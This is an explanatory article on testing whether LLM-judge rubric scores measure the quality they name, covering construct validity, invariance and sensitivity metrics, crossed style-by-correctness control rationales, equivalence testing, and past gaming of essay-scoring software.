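# Testing whether an LLM-scored rubric dimension measures what it names, using controlled rationales

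## What it means for a score to measure the quality it names

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score a text against written criteria. Researchers and companies use LLM judges where human marking would be slow or costly, or where no answer key exists yet. The text is often a rationale, the written reasoning that a person or an AI system gives for a decision. The criteria form a rubric, which divides overall quality into named dimensions, such as "handling of uncertainty", each with its own score. Each dimension has anchors, which are descriptions of what a text must show to earn a 1, a 3 or a 5. Naming a dimension implies that its score measures that quality, but the score may measure something else.

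Suppose an AI trading agent explains a trade, and an LLM judge gives the explanation 5 out of 5 for "constraint awareness". This dimension comes from *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), in which LLM judges scored rationales for trades under explicit portfolio limits. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell why the explanation earned it. The agent may have subtracted the cost of the trade from its cash, calculated the new position as a share of its equity, and compared its leverage (how far it relies on borrowed money) with the cap. Or the explanation may contain no arithmetic, only a confident sentence about staying well within the portfolio's limits.

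The anchors are part of the problem. Chang and colleagues point out that judges can read "considers constraints" in several ways, whereas a calculation is either written out or not. When they changed the anchors so that a score of 5 required written-out arithmetic, and had one judge rescore a sample, the dimension's average score fell.

### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is the quality that a score is meant to reflect. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. For a rationale, the construct is an attribute of the text. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Cronbach and Meehl held that testers must investigate construct validity whenever they accept no outside standard as fully adequate.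 Investment rationales lack such a standard, because returns arrive late and a good decision can still lose money.

In Cronbach and Meehl's main example of such an investigation, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating can use this correlation without interpreting it. But a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to be checked against other explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students take failure hard. If so, a threat to the students' finances should give different results from a threat of failure. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further studies in which the test correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. These results would make ambition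 hard to defend as an explanation.

Similarly, a constraint awareness score may reflect whether the writer checked the limits, or only how confidently the writer talks about them. On ordinary rationales, these two explanations often predict the same score, because a writer who has checked the limits usually mentions them too. A tester therefore needs texts for which the predictions differ, such as a bare but correct calculation, or a fluent paragraph that claims to respect a limit but breaks it. A control rationale is a text written for this purpose, with known correctness and style.

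In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick defines validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. Under this definition, which restates one from his 1989 handbook chapter, validity belongs to the meaning of the score, not to the test. Scores from the same LLM judge and rubric may therefore support a comparison between two long memos but not one between a long memo and a terse note.

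Messick named two threats to validity. One is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something outside the construct raises or lowers scores. A test of subject knowledge that requires hard reading gives poor readers scores that are too low, and a question with accidental clues gives some people scores that are too high. Likewise, a judge that marks down a correct calculation for being curt scores it too low, and a judge that rewards a confident mention of limits scores it too high. The other threat is construct underrepresentation, in which scores miss part of the construct, as they would if a judge looked at cash and never at leverage. Messick thought both threats are present in every assessment.

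Messick said that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Skill in communicating mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that some American teaching standards call "mathematical power". Likewise, if a firm wants rationales that a risk officer can audit, showing the working is part of constraint awareness, and a text that gives only the right conclusion deserves a lower score. Someone has to decide what the dimension includes before anyone can call the low score an error.

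### Reliability, and judges that share a shortcut

Reliability is how consistently scores repeat across runs or judges, regardless of what they measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from validity by the type of error. Reliability concerns random error, which scatters repeated measurements, while validity concerns systematic error, which pushes them the same way each time. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but useless for measuring temperature.

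Judges can agree perfectly without measuring the quality a score names. For example, three judges might each give a 5 to any rationale containing the words "cash", "leverage" and "limit", and a 2 to every other rationale. This fault is harder to notice than a thermometer stuck at one reading, because the scores vary from text to text. The scores also repeat exactly on every run and match between judges, so any agreement statistic will be at its maximum, although no judge has checked the arithmetic. Adding a fourth judge that scored the same way would not help, and neither would averaging, which only cancels errors that differ between judges. Messick's account allows for this problem, because the irrelevant variance that worried him was *reliable* variance.

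Real judges might share a shortcut because they have similar training and because the shortcut usually works. Chang and colleagues note that LLM judges tend to reward length, confidence, and text that resembles the memos in their training. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, observe that people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more, and that automated scoring models often learn to use length as a result. A judge that relies on such a shortcut can therefore do well as long as it is tested only on ordinary texts.

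Chen and colleagues tested how well the surface form of texts alone could predict the labels in five public sets that researchers can use to check judges. Given two answers at a time, their predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot comparisons. Random guessing would reproduce about half. The margin over chance is small for some of the sets, but it shows that a judge can reach at least that much agreement without responding to the construct.

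### Essays written to fool scoring software

Essay scoring had this problem a generation earlier. E-rater is an essay-scoring program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. In *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to trick the program into giving essays the wrong score. The 27 people who took part included students, linguistics professors and ETS assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it searched for. Each had to write some essays that e-rater would score too high and some that it would score too low, and explain why. Two trained readers then scored the essays on the GRE's six-point scale without knowing what each writer intended.

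The writers submitted 63 essays. They were right in 26 of the 30 cases where they predicted too high a score, and three of those essays scored at least three points above the human score. They were right in only 10 of the 24 cases where they predicted too low a score. A bibliography from the US National Council of Teachers of English, NCTE (2013), describes some of the tricks. Essays that repeated whole paragraphs earned a 6, as did essays that echoed key phrases from the question and agreed with it instead of analysing it. Subtle transitions and frequent literary allusions lowered scores.

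Powers and colleagues had also studied about 1,700 prospective graduate students who wrote GRE essays in good faith. On those essays, e-rater came within one point of human raters 93% of the time, and human raters came within one point of each other 99% of the time. On the trick essays, human raters still came within a point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater came within a point of them only about 65% of the time. Because the trick essays were written to break e-rater, they cannot show how often it misjudged real candidates, but they do show that a scoring rule can agree very closely with human raters on ordinary essays and still be fooled by a repeated paragraph.

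Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology went further and used essays with no meaning at all. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, his paper, explains that essay-scoring programs use numerical proxies for good writing. The BABEL generator was meant to show that a text full of the right proxies would score well even if it was incoherent. It takes a few keywords and produces grammatical nonsense in long, rare words. One essay on snow and holidays includes the question, "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

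Cahill and colleagues at ETS tested the claim on their own program, e-rater. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 essay questions, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version with new features, including one for coherence of discourse, scored many of them lower but still far too high. The researchers explain that e-rater adds up weighted features such as grammar, sentence variety and sophistication of vocabulary, and the nonsense essays did well on each. In high-stakes tests a human rater would normally have caught these essays, because ETS sends an essay to further readers when the program and a rater disagree by a large margin.

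Cahill and colleagues then built a detector that separated BABEL essays from honest ones without error on 41,260 test essays. Among more than 430,000 essays from real examinations, it flagged fewer than a hundred, nearly all of which human raters had already found very poor or impossible to score. The detector is a good filter, but it works largely because BABEL's vocabulary is so odd, and it does not make the scoring model better at identifying essays that make sense. Cahill and colleagues call BABEL just one kind of gaming strategy and want developers to work on the parts of writing that the features miss.

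These findings do not necessarily apply to language models. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tried similar tricks on an LLM-based scorer they had built to assess skills such as teamwork from short written answers. An earlier study of a different scorer had found that pasting in a second copy of an answer raised the score by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. On Walsh and Ivan's scorer, the same trick lowered the average from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the average, and answers to the wrong question scored much lower. Walsh and Ivan work for the testing company that owns the scorer, and they designed it to ignore writing style, so the results are little evidence about a general-purpose model with a hastily written rubric. They do show that shortcuts vary between scorers, so each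 scorer has to be checked for them.

A BABEL essay differs from a good essay in almost every respect, so a high score proves that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Researchers working on language-processing systems dealt with this problem by making small edits to texts. Chen and colleagues credit Ribeiro and colleagues with pairing two kinds of behavioural test, in which a tester makes an edit and states beforehand what should happen to the output. If a program labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, changing the name of the city should not affect the label, but changing "delicious" to "inedible" should. Contrast sets apply the second kind of test to existing test collections. An expert alters an item slightly so that the correct answer changes, and a system that relied on a pattern in the original collection gets the altered item wrong. Because the two versions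 differ so little, the tester knows what the system responded to or failed to respond to.

### What research on LLM judges has examined

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that people have adopted LLM judges faster than they have validated them. By their account, researchers have studied stability at length, testing whether a judge's verdict changes when the judge is run again, when two answers switch order, or when the prompt changes slightly. Researchers have paid much less attention to construct validity, and have mostly studied it by correlating judges' scores with human scores.

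That evidence is only as good as the human scores. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about psychiatrists' ratings of "compulsive rigidity", which may sample the trait no better than the test they are supposed to check. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that assessed LLM judges using SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings for qualities such as fluency. One paper gave the judge the original definition of fluency with a confusing addition, another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none. The scales also differed, from three points to a hundred, so a correlation with "human judgement of fluency" does not mean the same thing in all three. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges mix up separate dimensions such as fluency and relevance. This problem is related to what psychologists call halo, in which a general impression of a text affects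 its separate scores.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper based on a reading of commonly cited work that its authors call not exhaustive, so it does not count how many studies examined each topic. It also classifies judges' preference for longer answers as a reliability problem, which is debatable because a consistent preference for length is a systematic error, and the paper's own definition places systematic error under validity. Some of the bias research it classifies under reliability therefore bears on validity, though only on Messick's threat of irrelevant variance.

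A year later, Chen and colleagues made a narrower version of the complaint. They write that earlier studies tested whether a judge's verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the construct unchanged (invariance), but to their knowledge never whether the verdict changes when a minimal edit changes the construct (sensitivity). Walsh and Ivan's off-topic answers tested sensitivity only crudely, because they replaced the whole answer, and a judge could easily pass that test and still miss one wrong figure in a cash calculation.

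## Planning the comparison before writing any text

Planning starts with a written specification for a single dimension, listing which changes to a rationale should move the score, which should not, and how large a movement matters. Each dimension needs its own specification because the same change can matter for one and not for another. A judge scoring "constraint awareness" should catch a wrong figure in a cash calculation, but may be right to ignore it when scoring "uncertainty handling". The tester writes the specification before any scores exist, because almost any unexpected score is easy to explain away afterwards.

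### What should move the score

Chen and colleagues call an edit construct-changing if it changes the correct verdict and construct-preserving if it doesn't. The same edit can belong to either class, depending on the dimension. Making a sentence more formal preserves the construct if the judge is scoring whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but changes it if the judge is scoring tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine its class either. Replacing "some" with "all" can change the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not.

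Hedges, words such as "may" or "probably", are easy to put in the wrong class. Suppose a rationale reads, "This position may lose money if volatility rises. It is 5% of equity, under the 10% cap." If an editor deletes the first sentence, the rationale still checks the position against the cap, so its score for constraint awareness should stay the same. Its score for uncertainty handling should fall, because it no longer mentions a risk that matters to the decision. Chen and colleagues, who were testing whether judges notice scientific claims that overreach their evidence, originally included adding hedges in their list of harmless edits. They removed it because a hedge weakens a claim, and the strength of the claim was part of what the judges had to assess. They write that the list had looked fine despite contradicting itself.

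For uncertainty handling, the specification also has to define which hedges a text needs. The score should fall when a text expresses more or less confidence than the evidence supports. "Removing hedges lowers the score" would be a bad rule because some hedges are faults. "May" is honest in a forecast, but not in a statement of the agent's own cash balance, which the agent can look up.

An invented specification for two dimensions might look like this:

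| Edit to the rationale | Constraint awareness | Uncertainty handling |
|---|---|---|
| Replace long words with short ones | no change | no change |
| Turn a paragraph into a list | no change | no change |
| Delete a justified warning about volatility | no change | falls |
| Change a figure so that the trade breaks the leverage cap | falls | no change |
| Delete the comparison of leverage with the cap | falls | no change |

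The sizes should depend on how the scores will be used. If a firm compares trading agents whose average scores differ by about half a point, a style effect of that size could reverse the ranking. The firm might allow style to shift the average by at most 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and require a serious error to lower it by at least 1.0. The examples below use these invented limits.

### Invariance and sensitivity

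Chen and colleagues use the two classes of edit to express invariance (S) and sensitivity (R) as probabilities. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and let Tx be the same text after an edit T. Then:

S = Pr[J(Tx) = J(x)], where T is construct-preserving

R = Pr[J(Tx) ≠ J(x)], where T is construct-changing

A judge that keeps its verdict after 90 of 100 harmless edits and changes it after 40 of 100 substantive ones has S = 0.90 and R = 0.40. A perfect judge would score 1 on both. Both scores depend on the texts and the kinds of edit as well as the judge, so a tester has to report which edits they cover.

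Neither S, which measures invariance, nor R, which measures sensitivity, means much alone, because a judge that doesn't respond to the construct can still get a perfect score on one of them. A judge that gives every text a 4 has S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

Zhang and Yang (2026) found a judge close to the constant judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which compared older and newer versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. The newer version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It wrote a different justification for each proposal, and when it was asked only to list defects, its lists still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. The fault appeared when it converted its assessment into a score. This judge would probably have done very well on a test that used only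 harmless edits.

Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of S and R is possible. They imagine a judge that keeps its verdict with probability *s* after a construct-preserving edit and changes it with probability *r* after a construct-changing one. Since the two rules apply to different edits, *s* and *r* can take any values. This judge is artificial because it has to identify each edit's type, and in real judges the two numbers may well be related. But the proof shows that R can't be inferred from S by logic alone, however many harmless edits leave a judge's verdict unchanged.

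Averaging S and R into one score would give 0.5 to both the constant judge and the judge that always changes its verdict. A harmonic mean would give both of these judges 0 and a perfect judge 1, so Chen and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one. But a harmonic mean still wouldn't show whether a mediocre judge changed its verdict too rarely or too often, so they are right to require that R never be reported without S for the same judge, and that R be treated as uninterpretable if S falls below a floor set in advance.

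Comparing two judges takes more care, because a judge can gain sensitivity by giving up invariance. With rubric scores, for example, the tester has to decide how far a score must move before it counts as a changed verdict. A lower cut-off catches more real changes and more false ones. Here are invented results for two judges:

| Judge and cut-off | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A, any movement counts | 0.70 | 0.60 |
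| Judge A, only a full point counts | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Judge B, any movement counts | 0.92 | 0.45 |

If any change in score counts as a detection, judge A looks more sensitive than judge B (0.60 against 0.45). But judge A also reacts to 30% of harmless edits. When the tester raises each judge's cut-off until both have S = 0.92, judge A detects only 35% of the substantive changes and judge B detects 45%. Chen and colleagues therefore compare judges at matched invariance. They ask each judge for a grade and apply the cut-off themselves, so the method works even for commercial models whose internals they cannot see. It does require judges whose grades vary enough across the scale, and one of theirs had only two usable cut-offs.

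### Crossing style with correctness

S and R measure how often a verdict changes, but not how far or in which direction. A judge that raised its score whenever a calculation went wrong would have a high R. The tester can find the size and direction of the changes by comparing average scores for four kinds of control rationale.

Each set of four rationales starts from one base item, such as a portfolio, a proposed trade and the limits that apply to it. A writer produces a rich-correct, plain-correct, rich-wrong and plain-wrong rationale for that item. "Correct" refers to the dimension under test. A wrong rationale might miscalculate leverage if the dimension is constraint awareness, or express unjustified certainty if it is uncertainty handling. RM-Bench, a public test collection for models that rate chatbot answers, uses a similar design and gives each pair of answers in three styles. Chen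 and colleagues recommend that other test-makers copy it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a judge gives these average scores:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Plain | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Among the rich texts, correct ones score 4.4 − 3.3 = 1.1 points higher than wrong ones. Among the plain texts, the difference is 3.6 − 2.1 = 1.5 points. The substance effect is the average of these differences, 1.3. Rich style adds 4.4 − 3.6 = 0.8 points to a correct text and 3.3 − 2.1 = 1.2 points to a wrong one, so the style effect is 1.0. By the limits above, the substance effect is large enough, but the style effect is far too large.

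The interaction is the difference between the two style differences, 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. Rich style raises the score of a wrong text more than that of a correct one, perhaps because it makes the error harder to notice. Rich-correct texts may also score so near the top of the scale that they have little room to rise. The tester can check this second explanation by counting how many of them got a 5.

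It may be tempting to write only the plain-correct and rich-wrong texts, since they make the most striking contrast. In the example they differ by 3.6 − 3.3 = 0.3 points, which looks like a judge that barely prefers correct reasoning. But this difference is always the substance effect minus the style effect, here 1.3 − 1.0. With RC, PC, RW and PW as the four averages, the algebra is short:

substance effect = ½[(RC − RW) + (PC − PW)]

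style effect = ½[(RC − PC) + (RW − PW)]

substance effect − style effect = PC − RW

The RC and PW terms cancel, so two cells cannot separate the effects. A judge with a substance effect of 0.4 and a style effect of 0.1 would also produce a gap of 0.3. That judge responds weakly to both and might need clearer anchors. The judge in the table detects errors well but needs to stop rewarding polish. Chang and colleagues wrote control texts for only these two cells and compared them with ordinary rationales.

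Comparing rich-correct with plain-wrong texts has a different drawback, because it gives only the sum of the two effects, 4.4 − 2.1 = 2.3. Comparing ordinary good and bad rationales often has the same drawback.

The average style effect can also be zero even when style affects the judge's scores. If rich style raises half of the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the changes cancel out. S would reveal these changes, so it is worth calculating from the same texts.

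### What counts as one observation

Averages from real data have sampling error, and the analysis plan needs a method for estimating it. The simplest approach is to calculate the effects separately for each base item. One item's four scores give one style effect, one substance effect and one interaction, so 100 items give 100 of each. The tester then analyses these per-item effects instead of the four overall averages.

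Subtracting scores within each decision removes a large source of noise, because some decisions are easier to explain than others and all four of their rationales may get high scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two AI models on the same questions. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference between average scores if the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5.

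Repeated judge calls on the same text do not add independent observations. Suppose a tester scores the texts for 100 decisions five times each and treats the results as 500 independent decisions. If the judge gave the same scores every time, the reported uncertainty would shrink by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, although the repeats added no information. Chang and colleagues avoid this by treating the decision as the unit and using repeated calls only to average scores and measure agreement. Treating texts that share a source as independent can also understate uncertainty. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error, the usual measure of sampling error in an average, about three times larger.

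The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing items at random from the sample, with replacement, recalculating the effect, and repeating this thousands of times to measure how much the result varies. Each draw should take a whole base item, together with all its edited versions and judge calls. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to questions and their paraphrases, and Chen and colleagues apply it to sentences and their edits. Chen and colleagues also average within each sentence first, so that a sentence with many hedges, which allows many edits, doesn't count for more than one with few or none.

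Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many small evaluations and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every setting. He advises against them below 100 items, and his software doesn't calculate any statistics below 15. A tester with 40 base items can still use one difference per item but should choose an interval that works at that size. Arawjo also warns against running tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. That warning applies to studies that use the judge in place of human raters. This comparison studies the judge itself, so its raw scores are the right data.

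Repeating calls helps if the judge's scores vary from call to call, but the benefit is limited. In Miller's framework, the variance of an average difference is roughly (ω² + σ²/K)/n, where ω² is how much the true effect varies between items, σ² is the noise from one round of calls, K is the number of rounds and n is the number of items. Suppose ω² = 0.8 and σ² = 0.4. With 100 items and one round of calls, the standard error is about 0.11 points. Four rounds lower it to 0.095, and no number of rounds could bring it below 0.089. Doubling the items to 200 with one round lowers it to 0.077. Adding items takes more work than repeating calls, since someone has to write four texts for each, so a few repeated calls can still be worthwhile.

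Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls its randomness) just to reduce noise, because this can change the model's behaviour. Lowering it may not remove the noise either. At temperature zero, one of Chen and colleagues' judges reproduced its own grade only 41% of the time.

Adding judges is not a substitute for adding items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges made such similar errors that together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. *JudgeSense* (2026) retracted a claim from an earlier version because it rested on three judges from one vendor.

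### Small effects and many comparisons

Before writing the texts, the tester should calculate the smallest effect the study could detect. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, this is about 2.8 standard errors. If the style effect varies across items with a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 items give a standard error of 0.1 points, so the smallest detectable effect is 0.28 points. Chang and colleagues also assumed a standard deviation of 1 when they calculated this in advance, and got 0.29. They based their conclusions on the intervals they later observed, which is sensible because the assumed standard deviation may be wrong. A small pilot can provide a better estimate of it.

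Testing many dimensions also makes false discoveries more likely. Chang and colleagues planned to compare four trading agents, which makes six pairs, on six dimensions. If none of the 36 differences were real, a 5% threshold would produce 1.8 false discoveries on average. They used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. The list of comparisons has to stay fixed, because dropping disappointing ones after seeing the results would make the threshold too lenient. When tests overlap heavily, as they do when they use scores for the same texts, Arawjo recommends methods that lose less power, such as Romano and Wolf's, but only with at least 30 items.

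In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer version of Google's Gemma model seemed harsher than the older one by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 specially chosen proposals (p of about 0.045), but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for eleven tests. On a separate set of 220 proposals, the difference was only 0.11 standard deviations, and the interval included zero. The choice of texts may partly explain the larger difference on the 48 proposals, since half of them had been picked as clearly sound or clearly flawed. Control rationales are special texts too, so it makes sense to score some ordinary rationales alongside them and not to assume that an effect will be the same size in both.

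### Showing that style makes little difference

A good judge should have a style effect near zero, but a non-significant result does not establish this, because the study may have been too small to detect an effect. For *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) searched one psychology journal and found 108 articles containing the words "no effect". In almost all of them, that conclusion rested on a non-significant test.

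An equivalence test can show that an effect is smaller than some limit, though no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero. The tester picks the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.3 points in either direction, and runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of −0.3 or lower and the other to rule out an effect of 0.3 or higher. If both succeed, the tester may conclude that the style effect is negligible for the purpose at hand. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

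For paired differences with a standard deviation of 1 point, the usual formulas give these approximate requirements:

| Base items | Smallest detectable effect | Narrowest equivalence limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | ±0.41 |
| 100 | 0.28 | ±0.29 |
| 200 | 0.20 | ±0.21 |
| 400 | 0.14 | ±0.15 |

Both columns assume 80% power, and the last also assumes that the true effect is exactly zero. If the true style effect is 0.1, showing that it lies within ±0.3 takes more items. A plan with limits of ±0.3 therefore needs at least about 100 base items, or 400 texts. If three judges each score every text three times, that makes 3,600 judge calls.

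The choice of equivalence limits can decide the result. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares two audio systems on a five-point scale, with limits of ±0.25. The 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the systems counted as equivalent, but they would not have with limits of ±0.2. Someone who set the limits after seeing that interval could therefore have obtained either result.

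Researchers justify their limits in several ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a limit of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which was about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. It also reports results for limits of 5 and 7. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) also uses a fifth of a standard deviation, partly because half that limit would have required impractically large samples. Lakens accepts feasibility as a reason when neither theory nor practice offers a better one. For a rubric score, practice usually offers a better one, which is the size of the differences people want to interpret. If a study cannot collect enough data to test limits narrow enough for that purpose, it cannot show that style is harmless for that purpose.

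Zhang and Yang calculated the narrowest limits that each result would have passed, rather than setting limits in advance. They say this only rules out larger effects and does not show equivalence. They also say a result should count as inconclusive if the limits are too wide to be useful.

Equivalence tests can also need correction for multiple comparisons. A tester who plans to report whichever of six dimensions pass has six chances of a false success and should correct for them. No correction is needed if the claim is that style is harmless on all six dimensions, because all six tests must then pass, and adding dimensions only makes the claim harder to support.

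### Predictions that allow for an inconclusive result

Researchers preregister a prediction by recording it, along with the analysis they will use, before collecting the data. A prediction such as "the style effect will be small" is too vague, because almost any modest number would fit it. Allowing only two outcomes is also a mistake, because a noisy study would then have to count as a success or a failure. Chang and colleagues allowed for three outcomes when they predicted the scores of short, correct rationales: within 0.3 points of ordinary rationales, more than 0.5 points below them, or in between, which would be inconclusive. Strictly, they needed a fourth outcome for scores more than 0.3 points above those of ordinary rationales.

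A rule about the confidence interval can cover every case. *Null regions*, a paper on statistical inference, treats tests of difference and tests of equivalence as the same operation, in which the researcher marks out the values that would count against a claim and checks whether the interval avoids them all. For the style effect, with limits of ±0.3, the plan could specify these verdicts:

| 90% interval for the style effect | Verdict |
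|---|---|
| −0.10 to 0.20 | negligible |
| 0.05 to 0.28 | negligible, though probably not zero |
| −0.15 to 0.50 | inconclusive |
| 0.10 to 0.60 | inconclusive, though probably not zero |
| 0.84 to 1.16 | too large |

The last row is roughly what the invented judge would get with 100 base items and a standard deviation of 1 point. The substance effect needs only a lower limit. The judge passes if the whole interval is above 1.0, fails if it is all below 1.0, and otherwise gets no verdict. An estimate of 1.3 from the same study would have an interval of about 1.13 to 1.47, so the judge would pass. With 20 items, the same estimate would have an interval of about 0.91 to 1.69, so the judge would get no verdict.

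The plan should also commit the tester to treating an inconclusive result as inconclusive. The preregistration quoted in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) includes this commitment: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

A prediction also needs a condition under which it counts as wrong, and that condition should not be too hard to meet. Chen and colleagues recorded one for each of their main predictions. For example, they expected judges' sensitivity to two kinds of construct-changing edit to differ by 0.33, and agreed to count this as refuted if the gap was below 0.10. The measured gap was 0.12, so the prediction was not refuted, even though the gap was little more than a third of the expected size.

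The plan should include two checks on the procedure itself, and *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a version of both. The first compares texts with no real difference, such as identical texts scored twice under different labels. If this produces a "style effect", something is wrong with the analysis. The second introduces a change so large that any working judge should react to it, such as a trade ten times over the limit. If the judge misses it, there is little point in discussing its response to subtle errors.

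The tester then freezes the rubric, the prompt, the model version, the rules for excluding texts and the analysis code, because small differences in these can matter. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the prompt for the Mistral judge that gave nearly everything the same score, some of the variation in its scores came back. Chen and colleagues also fixed the hosting company, because different companies may run the same model at different levels of compression.

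Zhang and Yang recorded a digital fingerprint of their prompts, settings and code before each stage, so that anyone could detect later changes. They logged 17 amendments and labelled most of their tests as confirmatory or exploratory. This discipline helped at least once, when a comparison of two ways of revising proposals looked significant after nine proposals but the difference disappeared at the planned sample size of 20.

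Another of their results shows why the label "inconclusive" is useful. In an exploratory analysis, notes describing a proposal's defects appeared to bring old and new judges' scores closer together, by 0.21 standard deviations more than irrelevant notes did. Zhang and Yang registered a replication with a third family of models and got −0.08, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.33. They list this result as "null" in one table, but the interval contains the original 0.21. In their appendix on equivalence testing, they more accurately describe the replication as inconclusive.

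## Writing the control rationales and checking that they are sound

Once the specification is written, the tester has to write texts that differ only in the planned ways. A flaw in a text can produce the same odd score as a flaw in the judge, so the tester needs to check the texts before any judge scores them.

### One item in four versions

Each base item needs a correct answer that the tester can check without asking an LLM judge. Portfolio limits suit this well because a short program can calculate, for every text, whether a trade breaks them. Chang and colleagues list such a program as a future extension of their study. Other subjects take more work. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models, which rate chatbot answers, using correct and wrong answers written for the study. The researchers checked computer programs by running them and maths answers against known solutions,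 but needed people to check answers to general factual questions. They dropped a question if the "correct" answer contained an error or the "wrong" one lacked the planned error, and kept only 183 of 519. A tester who needs 100 base items should therefore draft many more.

Here is an invented item for constraint awareness. An account has $50,000 of equity, including $3,000 of shares in Company A. It may hold at most 10% of its equity, or $5,000, in any one company, so it can buy up to $2,000 more of Company A. It has plenty of cash and pays no trading fees.

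The writer starts with the rich-correct version and lists every fact in it: the size of the purchase, the current holding, the new holding, the equity, the percentage, the limit, and the conclusion that the new holding is below the limit. The plain-correct version must keep all seven facts. The writer then puts the same error in both versions.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Rich-correct | We recommend the purchase of a further $1,500 of shares in Company A. The account's existing holding in the company, which currently stands at $3,000, would consequently increase to a total of $4,500. Expressed as a proportion of the account's equity of $50,000, this amounts to 9%, and the resulting position would therefore remain below the applicable limit of 10%. |
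| Plain-correct | Buy $1,500 more of Company A. The holding goes from $3,000 to $4,500. That is 9% of the $50,000 equity, below the 10% limit. |
| Rich-wrong | We recommend the purchase of a further $2,500 of shares in Company A. The account's existing holding in the company, which currently stands at $2,000, would consequently increase to a total of $4,500. Expressed as a proportion of the account's equity of $50,000, this amounts to 9%, and the resulting position would therefore remain below the applicable limit of 10%. |
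| Plain-wrong | Buy $2,500 more of Company A. The holding goes from $2,000 to $4,500. That is 9% of the $50,000 equity, below the 10% limit. |

The wrong versions misstate the current holding as $2,000. The account holds $3,000, so buying $2,500 more would bring the holding to $5,500, or 11% of equity, which breaks the limit.

Two figures change because changing only one would make a poorer test. If the text misstated the holding but still recommended buying $1,500, the trade would stay within the limit and the error would do no harm. If the text recommended buying $2,500 but gave the holding correctly, the sum would not add up, and a judge could spot that without looking at the account. With both changed, the sums add up, and a judge can find the error only by comparing the text with the account. The prompt must therefore include the account details.

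The rich versions have 60 words and the plain ones 24, but the extra words add no claims. Even a phrase that sounds like filler can add one. For example, ending the rich-correct version with "leaving comfortable room for further purchases" would add a doubtful claim about the limit, since only $500 of room would remain.

### What each way of writing can isolate

The errors in the four versions come from minimal edits, so little else can explain a lower score. Style runs through a whole text, so changing it means rewriting the text, which can introduce unintended changes.

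Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in texts rewritten by language models. They asked GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of a text and change nothing else, but it nearly always corrected typos too. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then measure the effect of typos as well as sentiment. Rewrites can also change too little. In one film review, "the worst movie" became "the best movie", but the reviewer still gave it "a 2 instead of a 1".

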